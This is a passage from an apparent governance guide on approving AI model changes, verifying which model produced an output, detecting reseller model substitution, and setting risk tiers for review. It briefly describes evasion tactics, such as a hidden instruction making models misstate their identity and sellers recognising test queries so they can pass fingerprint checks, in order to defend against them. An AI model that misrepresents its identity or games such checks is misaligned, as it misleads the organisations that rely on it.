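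The test reduces the number of labels needed but can require many cases. At a tolerance of one point, Balachandran found that the number of labels was about 20,000 times the disagreement rate. A rate of 12% would need about 2,400 labels, drawn from at least 20,000 cases, so the bank with 10,000 complaints a year would wait at least two years for a pass. The test detects a clear regression sooner. In the experiments this took a median of 964 cases, or about five weeks of the bank's complaints. For an organisation of this size, rerunning a few hundred closed cases with known answers is the better first check. DISCERN suits high-volume uses where labels are expensive.

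The test also needs answers that a program can compare. Two versions will almost never summarise a complaint in identical words, so the bank would have to compare the proposed refunds and test the summaries some other way. The guarantee depends on a version giving the same answer each time it gets the same case, which language models often don't do. The guarantee also weakens if the mix of cases shifts during the test. Under sudden artificial shifts, the interval missed its target in about 16% of runs, and restarting the calculation every 2,000 cases cut this to 6.5%.

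Small losses can also add up. Ten updates that each raise the error rate by 0.9 points could all correctly pass at a tolerance of one point, yet the tenth version would be nine points worse than the one the organisation approved. Balachandran shows how to keep the chance of a false verdict low over a long series of updates, but this would not prevent the problem, because all ten verdicts would be correct. Comparing each new version with the originally approved one, as well as with its predecessor, catches the accumulated loss.

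### What three sets of rules treat as a significant change

US medical-device rules let a manufacturer get changes approved before making them. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the planned changes, their risks, and how it will test and introduce them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan, but a significant change outside the plan still needs one.

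The EU's AI Act works similarly. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. The Act defines this as a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after its sale, changes the provider specified in advance do not count. Balachandran suggests that his test's records could support the Act's logging and monitoring duties, though he does not claim legal compliance. Passing the test would not settle whether a modification is substantial.

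Canadian federal departments must assess the impact of systems that make or support administrative decisions, such as whether someone gets a benefit. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives upgraded analytical capabilities, a different client population and use for another service as examples of significant modifications. It excludes maintenance, security patches, moving the system unchanged to another host and retraining that "does not significantly impact the analytical capabilities or functioning". After a significant modification, the department must complete a new impact assessment. The government's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* adds that departments must review, approve and update published assessments on a schedule, including after changes to a system's functionality or scope of use. An earlier text of the Treasury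 Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required only review and updating, and the government's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposed adding approval.

All three sets of rules treat a new purpose as a reason for another review. They differ most on retraining. Under the American and European rules, a manufacturer can have retraining cleared in advance. A Canadian department has to judge whether retraining significantly affected the system, which is hard to do without testing. The exemption for a new host is riskier for a language model than for a system that follows fixed rules, because the new host may compress the model's weights or use different software around them.

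Even a strict check on every output may not remove the need to approve a new version, because fixed rules only catch the kinds of error that somebody wrote a rule for, and a new version may make different ones. In *ClinGuard*, Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026) propose a separate layer of fixed rules for coordinating hospital care. The layer checks each action that an AI assistant suggests, and it stays the same when the hospital replaces the assistant. They argue that this stability helps a hospital comply with the FDA's change-control regime, but they have not tried the system in live care.

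### Record only, retest or approve again

None of these rules specifies what a company should do when a provider redirects a model name. The three classes below are inferred from the rules and the measurements above.

| Class | When it applies | Examples | What happens to the entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Record only | Nothing that could alter an answer has changed | A new price; a retirement notice; faster service with unchanged weights | The owner adds a dated note |
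| Retest | Answers may change, but the use, the people affected and the model's powers stay the same | A new version; compressed weights; retraining; a new host; an edited system prompt | The entry covers the changed setup only after it passes |
| Approve again | The use, the people affected or the model's powers change, or a retest fails | Complaints about mortgages as well as cards; a tool that pays refunds; an unapproved fallback model | The old approval does not cover the change |

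Retests are quick only if the approver sets the pass mark in advance, as in the FDA's plans. For the complaints model, the bank could require that the new version make no more wrong refunds than the old one on the 500 closed complaints, with at most two newly wrong refunds and none above £50. A version that meets these limits can replace the old one without a second full approval. If the limits aren't written down before the retest, the team that wants the new version will be tempted to choose them after seeing the results.

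Some changes arrive without notice, so the bank also needs a regular check on the pinned model. Each week it could rerun a random sample of closed complaints and compare the refunds with the saved ones, after measuring how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. The sample can't be too small, because if an update alters 2% of answers, a sample of 50 has a 36% chance of missing them all (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36), while a sample of 200 has about a 2% chance.

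During a retest, the bank can keep using the old version if it is pinned and still available. If the provider has already replaced it, the new version is unregistered until it passes, and a person has to approve each output before the bank acts on it.

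## Checking which model produced an output

A registry entry helps only if the organisation knows that the registered version produced the output. The organisation can establish this with near certainty if the model file is on its own computers. If the model runs on someone else's computers, the organisation sees only the answers and whatever the seller attaches to them, so most of the evidence is statistical.

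### Files the organisation holds

A hash, the short code that identifies a file by its contents, can do more than link a file to its registry entry. The bank in the earlier example could use hashes as follows:

1. When the validators finish their tests, a program computes a hash for every file in the model, including the weights and the settings.
2. The bank saves the hashes in the registry entry, where the team that runs the model can't edit them.
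3. Whenever the model starts, the software that runs it computes the hashes again and stops if any of them differ.
4. The software saves the hash with each output.

Without the last step, the bank could show that the approved file is on the server today, but not that the same file generated a letter three weeks ago.

SHA-256 is a common type of hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. A match therefore shows that two files are identical, but not where the first one came from. If an employee downloaded a doctored model and copied the hash from the same web page, every later check would match.

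A digital signature helps with this problem. The publisher has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a linked public key, which anyone can have. It hashes each of the model's files and uses the private key to sign the list of hashes. The bank hashes its own copy of the files and checks the signature with the public key. The check fails if anyone has changed even one file or signed with a different key. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes a specification for signing models this way.

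The bank still has to know that the public key belongs to the publisher. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (McCann, 2026) describes one solution, a free signing service called Sigstore. The publisher logs in with an existing account, receives a short-lived certificate and signs the file, and a public log records the signature. The bank then checks which account signed the file, so it doesn't have to manage a collection of keys.

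A valid signature shows who published a file and that nobody has changed it since. It isn't evidence that the model is safe or accurate, because a publisher can sign a bad model. Attackers can also manipulate the people who hold the signing keys, which is how McCann explains the 2024 backdoor in xz-utils, a widely used compression program.

A publisher's signature also doesn't show which registry supplied the file. In an attack called dependency confusion, someone uploads a package to a public registry under the name of a company's internal package, with a higher version number, and the company's software downloads the public package instead. According to McCann, a researcher demonstrated this in 2021 against Apple, Microsoft, PayPal and more than 30 other organisations. McCann proposes that the registry add its own signature and that customers' software reject files from any registry the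 customer hasn't listed.

McCann writes about software packages, but his proposal would suit an internal model registry. If the bank's registry signed only approved files, and its servers loaded only files with that signature, an unapproved model couldn't run on them. The signed record would also have to include the permitted use, or the recruitment department could still run the complaints model.

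An AI bill of materials lists what went into a model, such as its base model, training data, software and licences. SPDX and CycloneDX, two common formats for software bills of materials, also have fields for AI. The publisher fills in the list and signs it, and the buyer compares it with the registry entry. If someone later finds a fault in a base model, the buyer can search its lists for every model built on it. But the list is the publisher's own statement, and inspecting the file won't reveal what the publisher left out.

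| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matching hash | The file is identical to the one in the registry | Whether that file was genuine |
| Valid publisher's signature | Who signed the file, and that it hasn't changed | Whether the model is safe or accurate |
| Valid registry signature | Which registry supplied the file | Whether that registry reviewed it properly |
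| Signed bill of materials | What the publisher claims to have used | Whether the claim is true and complete |
| Hash saved with the output | Which file produced the output, if the log is reliable | Whether the output is correct |

### What a reply over the network contains

When a program calls a model over the internet, the reply usually includes the model's name, a request number and a count of tokens, the pieces of text the provider charges for. If the program calls the model's maker directly, the name is good evidence, because it would be wrong only if the maker misreported it. But a reseller, which passes requests on to a model it may not own, can put any name in the reply.

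Asking a model what it is doesn't reliably identify it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, asked several open models who they were, 500 times each. The answers contained only a family name and a developer. When the researchers asked for details such as the model's size, fewer than 5% of the answers were right. The researchers also got other companies' models to claim to be Meta's LLaMA by adding one hidden instruction, although some answers contradicted it.

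### Identifying a model from its answers

Fingerprinting relies on differences in how models answer questions. LLMmap, a widely used tool, sends a fixed set of questions, converts the answers into numbers and finds the known model whose answers are closest. A smaller distance means a better match. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) notes that fingerprints from answers alone are less reliable than those from a model's internal parameters, because answers vary more.

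A second approach only tests whether a suspect service behaves like a trusted one. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use five simple questions that ask the model to pick from a short list, for example of numbers, letters or colours. Models that are told to pick at random still have favourites, and these differ between models. The test has three steps:

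1. The tester asks the official service each question 1,000 times and saves the counts.
2. The tester asks the suspect service each question 50 times, with the same settings.
3. A program compares the two sets of counts for each question and combines the five results into a single p-value, which is the probability of differences at least this large if the services behave identically. A p-value of 0.05 or less counts as a failure.

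Suppose the official model picks the number 7 in 600 of 1,000 answers, and the suspect model picks it in 15 of 50. If both models picked 7 at the same rate, the best estimate of that rate would be 615 out of 1,050, or 58.6%, and we would expect about 29 sevens from the suspect model. The standard chi-squared test gives a p-value of about 0.00003.

The other four questions may show no difference. If each had a p-value of 0.5, the plain average of the five would be 0.4, which would hide the one clear result. Miao and colleagues instead convert each p-value *p* to tan[π(½ − *p*)], average the converted values, and convert that average back to a p-value. A p-value of 0.5 becomes zero, but 0.0001, the lowest they allow, becomes about 3,183. The average of the five is then about 637, which converts back to 0.0005, so the suspect fails.

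Miao and colleagues tried this on 16 current models and all 240 ways of substituting one for another. For the four models in their cost analysis, the test gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time with 250 requests, which cost between $0.003 and $0.048. Collecting the saved counts from the official service added a one-time cost of up to $0.96 per model. A failed test doesn't prove substitution, because a hidden instruction, a search tool or a changed setting can also alter the answers, and the test doesn't identify the cause.

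In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) designed a test that should react less to such changes. It uses questions about obscure facts with numerical answers. They keep the questions that the official model answers the same way every time, even if the answer is wrong, because another model is unlikely to repeat the same mistake. To set a limit, they measure how often the official model contradicts its saved answers and add an allowance for chance. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the contradiction rate was 1.3% on 224 questions, and the limit works out at about 4.4%. One reseller's Sonnet contradicted 13.4% of the saved answers and failed. Another's contradicted 5.4% but passed, because a true rate of 4.4% could easily produce that result by chance.

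### Which substitutions escape which tests

Cai and colleagues compared how well older methods detect several kinds of model substitution, including the use of quantised weights (the compressed weights described earlier). One method is a text classifier, a program that learns to recognise each model's writing style. Another is model equality testing (MET), which checks whether two sets of answers could come from the same model.

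| What the seller does | Methods that failed or weakened |
| --- | --- |
| Runs quantised weights | Text classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than a coin toss. Benchmark scores barely changed. MET caught fewer than one in five cases on smaller models. |
| Sends some requests to a substitute | With 20% of answers from the substitute, MET flagged the service about as often as it would flag an honest one. |
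| Recognises test questions and sends them to the real model | Identity questions and public benchmarks no longer work. |
| Hides the temperature setting | A low benchmark score could come from the setting or from another model. |
| Withholds log probabilities | The tester can't compare them. |

Log probabilities are a model's figures for how likely each next piece of text is. They change with small changes in the weights, and Cai and colleagues consider comparing them the strongest software method. The tester needs a copy of the genuine model, though, so the method doesn't work for models whose makers keep the weights private. The figures also vary with the hardware and software used to run the model. Comparing the text itself doesn't require log probabilities, but in Cai and colleagues' trial of 100 questions, answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from local copies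 of the same open model, even when the model always picked the most likely word.

Newer tests do better against partial substitution. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) report using a few hundred queries to detect a substitute that answered 10% of requests, while keeping false alarms within their limit on all 26 honest endpoints they tried. Their results cover two model families. In simulations by Fang and colleagues, two rounds of questions caught 95% of cases once a cheap substitute answered a large enough share of requests. That minimum share ranged from 15% to 34%, depending on the pair of models. For substitutes in the same price class, it ranged from 22% to 55%.

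None of these tests fully protects against a seller who recognises the test. Fang and colleagues reduce the risk by generating fresh questions that resemble ordinary requests. An organisation could also mix test questions into its normal traffic, so they don't arrive as a burst of 250 nearly identical calls from a new account.

### An audit of unofficial resellers

In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues studied services that sell access to well-known models without documenting where they send the requests. Among papers from two 2024 AI conferences, they found 92 projects whose code called language models, and 21 of these used at least one such service. They then searched GitHub for the services' web addresses and identified 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Individuals whose identities were unclear ran 15 of the 17 services, and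 four have since closed.

Between September and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested the same eight models from each of three resellers, for a total of 24 endpoints (one model from one seller). LLMmap matched 11 endpoints (45.83%) to a different model from the one advertised. Another three (12.50%) matched the right model but differed substantially from the official service. The researchers call a match probabilistic evidence, not proof of which model is running or what the seller intended. They also stress that passing one check doesn't verify later requests, and that their findings on identity don't extend to the 14 resellers they didn't test.

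Some of the 11 failures look like stronger evidence of substitution than others. LLMmap identified one reseller's GPT-5-mini as GPT-5 and another's GPT-4o-mini as GPT-4o. A reseller trying to save money would have no reason to supply the larger model, so these may be mistakes by the tool. LLMmap also identified two resellers' GPT-5 as GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on competition mathematics. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model of that size should have done much worse. The tool may have named the wrong substitute, or the resellers may have sent only some requests to GLM-4-9B.

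How many of the 11 are genuine depends on how often LLMmap flags honest sellers. Zhang and colleagues tested it on three honest and three dishonest endpoints that they had set up. It wrongly flagged honest ones 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutes. Their second test, MET, gave false alarms 4.67% of the time and missed 18.67% of substitutes. But when Fang and colleagues tried LLMmap on 16 honest endpoints, it flagged five. After they changed the instructions and settings, it flagged honest endpoints in 19 of 30 trials, and MET did so in 29 of 30. Their own method had no false alarms in either experiment, though they had an interest in making it look better than the other two.

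If all 24 endpoints had served the models they advertised, a 3% false-alarm rate would have produced about one failure, and a rate of five in 16 would have produced seven or eight. The audit found 11, more than either rate would produce, so some substitution remains likely, but the audit is poor evidence that nearly half of the endpoints served substitutes.

In a field audit, Fang and colleagues flagged 7 of 28 endpoints from six resellers, though two of the seven were close to the threshold. Six of the seven were Claude models. GPT-5.4 passed at all six resellers. The researchers did not establish what caused the failures.

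#### The right fingerprint with half the accuracy

Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, through Google's official service, but about 37% through the three resellers. On a legal test, its scores were 40 to 43 percentage points lower through the resellers. Yet LLMmap identified the model at all three resellers as Gemini-2.5-flash.

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the resellers may have saved money by turning off or reducing the model's "thinking", the extra text it generates before it answers. The three MedQA scores fell by almost the same amount, between 46.5 and 47.2 points, which could also mean that the resellers shared a supplier or software that dropped the setting. Zhang and colleagues report that 11 of the 17 services use software from the same family of open-source projects.

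Whatever the cause, an approver who checked only the model's identity would have accepted answers that were wrong more than half the time. The organisation therefore also needs to run its own test cases, such as the bank's 500 closed complaints, through the reseller and compare the score with the one in the registry.

A test can also fail to detect a substituted model if both models score about the same on it. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, scored 42.9% on a set of difficult science questions, close to GPT-4o-mini's 44.6%. On competition mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.3% and GPT-4o-mini scored 14.4%. If the bank tested only with the science questions, it could mistake one model for the other.

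### What a passed test is worth

Suppose a test flags 90% of endpoints that serve a substitute model and 5% of those that serve the advertised one. The probability that an endpoint that passes is serving the advertised model depends on how common substitutes are. The table shows this effect for 1,000 endpoints.

| | 10% are substitutes | 40% are substitutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Substitutes that pass | 10 of 100 | 40 of 400 |
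| Honest endpoints that pass | 855 of 900 | 570 of 600 |
| Chance that an endpoint with a pass is a substitute | 10 / 865 = 1.2% | 40 / 610 = 6.6% |
| Chance that a flagged endpoint is honest | 45 / 135 = 33% | 30 / 390 = 7.7% |

The same test would be nearly useless for showing that a maker's own service was dishonest. If only one in 1,000 of these endpoints served a substitute model, about 98% of the test's flags would be false alarms.

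The 90% in this example also assumes a type of substitute that the test detects well. If the seller quantises the weights and the test detects only 20% of such cases, 320 of the 400 substitutes in the right-hand column pass. The chance of substitution after a pass would then be 36%, only slightly lower than the 40% before the test.

An organisation can only guess the starting share for its own reseller. The audits flagged 46% and 25% of endpoints, but a flag doesn't confirm a substitution, and neither audit used a random sample of resellers.

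Price is also a doubtful guide. In Fang and colleagues' study, seven resellers sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices. The cheaper version failed at five of them and the more expensive version at one. Zhang and colleagues found no relation between price and loss of accuracy and concluded that paying more doesn't protect buyers, but with only 24 endpoints they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

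### Products that don't disclose their base model

One reseller that Zhang and colleagues audited sold a model as GPT-4o-mini for 1.09 times the official price. LLMmap matched the model's answers to Qwen2.5-7B, MET showed that they differed from the official model's on both science and mathematics questions, and the model's accuracy in mathematics was sharply lower. This is one of the audit's better-supported cases, because different kinds of evidence suggest that the model was not GPT-4o-mini. A buyer who relied on the name would have recorded an OpenAI model in the registry, although the product probably used a smaller model from Alibaba.

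Many products are harder to check because the vendor gives the model its own name. If a payroll company sells "PayAssist 2", the buyer has no official version to compare it with. The buyer can instead compare its answers with those of likely base models, and Miao and colleagues describe a way to pick the best match from such a list. In simulations, their method usually picked the right model. But it picks the closest candidate even if the true base model isn't on the list, and any further training by the vendor may have changed the response patterns the method relies on.

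The buyer should ask the vendor for the base model and its version in writing. A fingerprint can contradict the vendor's answer but can't replace it, because a fingerprint doesn't show the licence, the training data or where the vendor sends customers' text.

### Proof from secure hardware

Secure hardware can provide evidence that doesn't depend on the model's answers. Some processors can run a program in protected memory that the computer's owner can't read or change. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could use this to show which model it runs:

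1. The processor starts the provider's software in protected memory and computes hashes of the operating system and the program that runs the model.
2. That program checks the hash of the model's weights before it loads them.
3. The hardware produces a signed report of what it started, called an attestation.
4. The customer verifies the signature and compares the hashes with those of the published software. An encrypted connection runs from the customer directly into the protected memory, so the provider can't replace the answers on the way.

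For an open model, anyone can compute the right hash for the weights. The maker of a private model can keep the weights secret and still show that their hash hasn't changed since last month. The customer then knows it's the same model, but has to trust the maker about what that model is. A seller can't evade this check by recognising test questions, because the evidence concerns the running software and weights.

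In Cai and colleagues' trial with a small Llama model, the protection cut the server's text output by 2.9% when it handled 64 requests at once and by 15.4% when it handled one. The larger obstacle is that providers must install suitable hardware, publish the program that runs the model and offer the reports. Customers also have to trust the hardware's manufacturer instead of the provider.

### The least evidence to ask for

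The minimum below is inferred from the strengths and weaknesses of these methods, not taken from a published standard. Uses that could do serious harm may need more.

| Where the output came from | Least evidence |
| --- | --- |
| A local model file | A publisher's signature or other trusted source for the original download, a hash that matches the registry entry, and a log that links the hash to the output |
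| The maker's official service | A log of a direct call from the organisation's own account, with the time, the request number and the exact version in the reply |
| A reseller | The seller's legal identity, a written statement of the model, version and upstream supplier, a recent pass on a comparison with the official service, a similar score on the organisation's own task, and saved replies |
| Pasted text of unknown origin | The original conversation or an export from the tool, with the model's name and the time; otherwise the record should read "model unknown" |

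A cloud company that documents its arrangement with the model's maker counts as an official service. Zhang and colleagues also exclude such companies from their definition of unofficial resellers. For a reseller, a valid hardware attestation could replace the statistical comparison, but the organisation would still need to run the test on its own task, because the instructions and settings may still differ.

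For resellers, Zhang and colleagues recommend a stricter check that combines LLMmap, MET, three sessions on a benchmark and a review of the seller's legal registration. An endpoint that fails any of these is rejected. They also advise repeating a few fingerprint questions every day or every few thousand requests. Repetition is sensible because a reseller can switch models overnight, but it also makes a false alarm more likely. If each daily check had a 3% chance of wrongly flagging an endpoint that serves the advertised model, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days would be about 60% (1 − 0.97^30 ≈ 0.60). A flag from a short daily check should therefore lead to a longer test before anyone accuses the seller.

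Software designed to recognise a model's writing can't establish which model produced pasted text. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a classifier was about 98% accurate at telling different models apart, and about 80% accurate for larger and smaller models in the same series. But that classifier was trained on samples from the models it was choosing between. An email that a colleague has shortened and partly rewritten may come from a model that wasn't in the training data. Watermarks, hidden patterns that some providers add to text, can't establish the version either, because a provider can use the same mark for several models. If the colleague can't find the original conversation, the approver has to judge the email without test results for any model.

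## How the possible harm sets the approval level

An approver who can't find out which model wrote an email can still consider what would happen if the email were wrong. A mistake in a lunch invitation does almost no harm, but wrongly refusing someone a disability benefit can leave them unable to pay the rent. Many AI policies therefore use risk tiers based on possible harm, with stricter checks and more senior approval required at the higher tiers.

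Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is a useful example because the government publishes the directive, its scoring system and completed assessments. It applies only to administrative decisions, which are those that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. According to the government's guide to its scope, the directive covers a chatbot that officers use to recommend a course of action, but not generative AI that summarises an unclassified news article for colleagues.

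### Canada's scored questionnaire

Before launching a system, a department must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The wording of its questions appears in Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025). They ask, for example, who developed the system, whether its algorithm is a trade secret, whether the effects of a decision are reversible, and whether those effects will be brief, last for years or never end. The Government of Canada scores the answers in three steps:

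1. The department answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Questions about data can add 55 points, impact 52, the project 22, the system 17, the algorithm 15 and the type of decision 8.
2. It answers 41 questions about safeguards, worth up to 77 points. If it gets at least 80% of these (62 points or more), it takes 15% off its risk score.
3. It divides the result by 169, and the percentage gives the level.

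A system with 90 risk points would score 53%, which is Level III. If the department also had 62 points for safeguards, the risk points would fall to 76.5, or 45%, which is Level II. Under the April 2023 version of the directive, shown below, a person has to make the final decision in each case at Level III but not at Level II.

| Level | Score | Likely effects of a decision | Outside experts | Final decision | Approval for the system to operate |
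| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | 0–25% | Little or none; reversible and brief | None | The system can make it | Nobody |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; likely reversible and short-term | At least one | The system can make it | Nobody |
| III | 51–75% | High; hard to reverse and ongoing | At least one | A person | Deputy head |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | At least two | A person | Treasury Board |

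A deputy head is the most senior official in a department, and the Treasury Board is a committee of ministers. They approve the system as a whole, so theirs is a model approval. The human final decision at Levels III and IV is closer to an output approval, because someone has to make it in every case. In that version, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat required neither at Levels I and II. For example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for an employment-insurance tool list the required approval as "None", as does its assessment of an AI assistant for a backlog of pay cases.

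The last column may be out of date, because the government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft from November 2024, would have an assistant deputy minister (a senior official below the deputy head) approve systems at Levels I and II. Staff would also take part in quality assurance for these systems and could override their decisions. The approvers at Levels III and IV would stay the same.

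The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists stronger "senior-level accountability" among the 2025 changes but doesn't name the approvers. The government adopted at least part of the draft, including departments' duty to approve their assessments, but the final text differs in places. For instance, peer review is subsection 6.3.6 in the draft and 6.3.7 in the government's current guide. A department should therefore look up the approver in Appendix C of the directive in force.

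The review by outside experts takes too long for a letter that must go out within days. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* suggests allowing one to three months and choosing reviewers with at least five years' experience. A system without an assessment has no level, and the directive has no shorter route for approving a single output from one. It therefore seems that an officer who receives such an output should decide the case from the file instead.

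#### A severe decision can get a low score

The table pairs each score with a description of the harm, but the two may not match. A system that got the maximum on every question about impact and the type of decision, and zero on everything else, would have 60 points, or 36%. That would put it in Level II, although its decisions could be irreversible and very harmful. In practice it would also get points for its data and algorithm, but it would need about 27 more to reach Level III. An organisation that copies the questionnaire should add a rule that puts systems that could cause irreversible harm in the top tier, whatever their score.

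The treatment of missing information is a bigger problem for unregistered models. If a department doesn't know the answer to a question, the government instructs it to choose the option with the lowest score. That does limited damage in Canada, where the department has to complete the assessment again before launch and, from Level II, outside experts check the answers. But with an unregistered model, the less a team knew about the model, the safer it would look. Questions about the system and its algorithm are worth up to 32 points, or 19% of the total, so not knowing the answers could lower the result by most of a level. For unregistered models, an unknown answer should get the highest plausible score.

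### Three other ways to set a tier

The US bank guidance SR 26-2 and the EU's AI Act also link the amount of control to risk. So does M-25-21, a 2025 memorandum in which the US Office of Management and Budget sets rules for federal agencies' use of AI.

| Policy | What puts a use in a higher tier | Whose harm counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Canada's directive | A questionnaire score | People, communities and ecosystems |
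| SR 26-2 | How much business depends on the model and what it is for, considered with the model's own weaknesses | The bank |
| M-25-21 | The output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety | Mainly the public |
| EU AI Act | The use is on a list, or the AI is a safety component of certain regulated products | People's health, safety and fundamental rights |

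#### US bank guidance

The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies separate a model's importance from its quality. They call this importance materiality, and it depends on the model's exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much a bank's decisions depend on the model, which a bank might measure by the size of the loan portfolio affected. Purpose is what the model is for, and models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally count as riskier. The bank considers materiality alongside the model's inherent risk, which comes from its complexity, its assumptions and the quality of its data.

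Separating materiality from inherent risk is useful for unregistered models, even though SR 26-2 doesn't cover generative AI. An approver usually knows what the output is for and how much money depends on it, and can judge materiality from that even though the model's inherent risk is unclear because nobody has assessed it.

The guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, so it is a poor measure of harm to customers. A wrongly refused £200 refund is immaterial to a large bank, but the money could be a family's food budget for the week. A bank that uses the materiality test for output approvals should ask separately how an error would affect the customer.

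#### US federal agencies

M-25-21 has only one higher tier, called high-impact AI. A use belongs there if the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Human oversight doesn't automatically take a use out of this tier. The agency must then follow seven minimum practices:

- test the AI before deployment
- complete an impact assessment
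- monitor its performance and any harmful effects
- train the people who operate it
- provide human oversight and accountability
- offer the people affected a remedy or appeal
- consult users and the public

An agency that can't meet these requirements has to stop using the AI for that purpose, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

The "principal basis" test in M-25-21 is narrower than the Canadian test. If an officer reads a claimant's whole file and also a model's summary of it, the Canadian directive applies because the summary supports the decision. Whether M-25-21 applies depends on how much of the decision rests on the summary. An easy way to apply this test to a single output is to ask what the decision would rest on without that output. An underwriter with only a credit score would have nothing left. The test's weakness is that an officer who only skimmed the file can claim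 to have relied on it.

#### The EU's high-risk list

The AI Act attaches most of its duties to high-risk systems. The *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025) lists areas in which a system can be high-risk, including education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and justice. A system in one of these areas is not considered high-risk if it doesn't pose a significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or improves the result of work a person has already completed. However, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

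Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review. The European Union also narrowed the definition of a safety component to AI that could harm the health and safety of people or property. The European Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which high-risk systems can follow fewer of the Act's requirements because product-safety law already gives equal protection, according to *AI Act Documents*.

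Unapproved use of an AI system can give an organisation unexpected legal duties. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, whoever changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. A recruiter who uses an ordinary chatbot to rank applicants may be making such a change. It's less clear whether the employer takes on those duties if it had banned the chatbot and didn't know the recruiter was using it, but it would be unwise to rely on that defence.

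### What a review is worth

All four policies start from how the output will be used, so a missing registry entry doesn't change how much harm an action can do. A mistaken £90 refund costs £90 whether or not the model is registered. But the organisation does lose its evidence about how likely the model is to be wrong, and a simple formula shows how much this can matter.

Let *p* be the chance that an output contains a harmful error, *d* the share of such errors that a reviewer catches, and *L* the loss from one error. A review lowers the expected loss from *p* × *L* to *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*, because only the errors that the reviewer misses cause a loss. The value of the review is the difference, *p* × *d* × *L*.

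Suppose a model drafts price quotations for a builder, each error costs £10,000, and a reviewer catches 60% of errors. If tests show that the model gets 1% of quotations wrong, reviewing a quotation saves an average of £60. If the builder uses an untested model that gets 5% wrong, a review saves an average of £300. A review that costs £80 saves money only if the error rate is above about 1.3%, so it is worthwhile for the second model but not the first.

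| | Expected loss | Cost of review | Total per quotation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tested model, no review | £100 | £0 | £100 |
| Tested model with review | £40 | £80 | £120 |
| Unregistered model, no review | £500 | £0 | £500 |
| Unregistered model with review | £200 | £80 | £280 |

Reviewing the unregistered model's quotation is well worth doing, but it doesn't make up for the missing tests. Even with the review, the quotation's total cost is almost three times that of an unreviewed one from the tested model. To bring the expected loss down to £100, the reviewer would have to catch 80% of errors, and the builder would still have to pay for the review. The formula only compares reviewing an output with using it unreviewed. The builder can also write the quotation by hand, and should if the model saves less than £280 in work and human error.

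The 60% is invented, and real reviewers may catch far fewer errors. The rate may also be lower for an unregistered model, because the reviewer has no list of the model's usual mistakes. At 15%, the review would be worth £75, less than it costs. The expected loss would be £425 even with a review, so the builder would need a better check or a different model before sending the quotation.

A fuller calculation would subtract the cost of false alarms. If the reviewer wrongly rejected 5% of good quotations and each wrong rejection cost £200 in delays, the value of a review would fall by about £10.

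#### When the error rate is a guess

In practice nobody knows an unregistered model's exact error rate. The builder might think 1% and 9% equally likely. The average is still 5%, so reviewing a single quotation is still worth £300. But the uncertainty matters a lot for 1,000 quotations, because the builder should expect either about 10 errors or about 90, rather than 50.

A test can quickly distinguish between these two possibilities. If the builder runs the model on 50 past jobs with known prices, the chance of seeing no errors is about 61% at the lower rate and about 1% at the higher one, so a run with no errors would make the lower rate far more likely. The test may not be worth running for one urgent quotation, but for 1,000 quotations it would probably cost much less than the £80,000 needed to review each one individually. The more often people use an unregistered model for the same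 task, the stronger the case for testing and registering it.

### Why the sum can't settle everything

A 1% chance of losing £10,000 and a 0.01% chance of losing £1 million have the same expected loss, £100, so the formula gives a review the same value in both cases. A company can absorb many losses of £10,000 and learn from them, but it cannot recover from a £1 million loss that closes it, or reverse a death that someone has valued at £1 million.

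The formula is also least reliable for rare disasters. An organisation would need about 30,000 test cases without an error to be 95% confident that a model's error rate is below 0.01%, and it won't have them for a model that nobody has reviewed. If it assumes a rate of 0.01% and the true rate is 0.1%, the review is worth ten times the value it calculated, and it might find this out only after the harm has happened.

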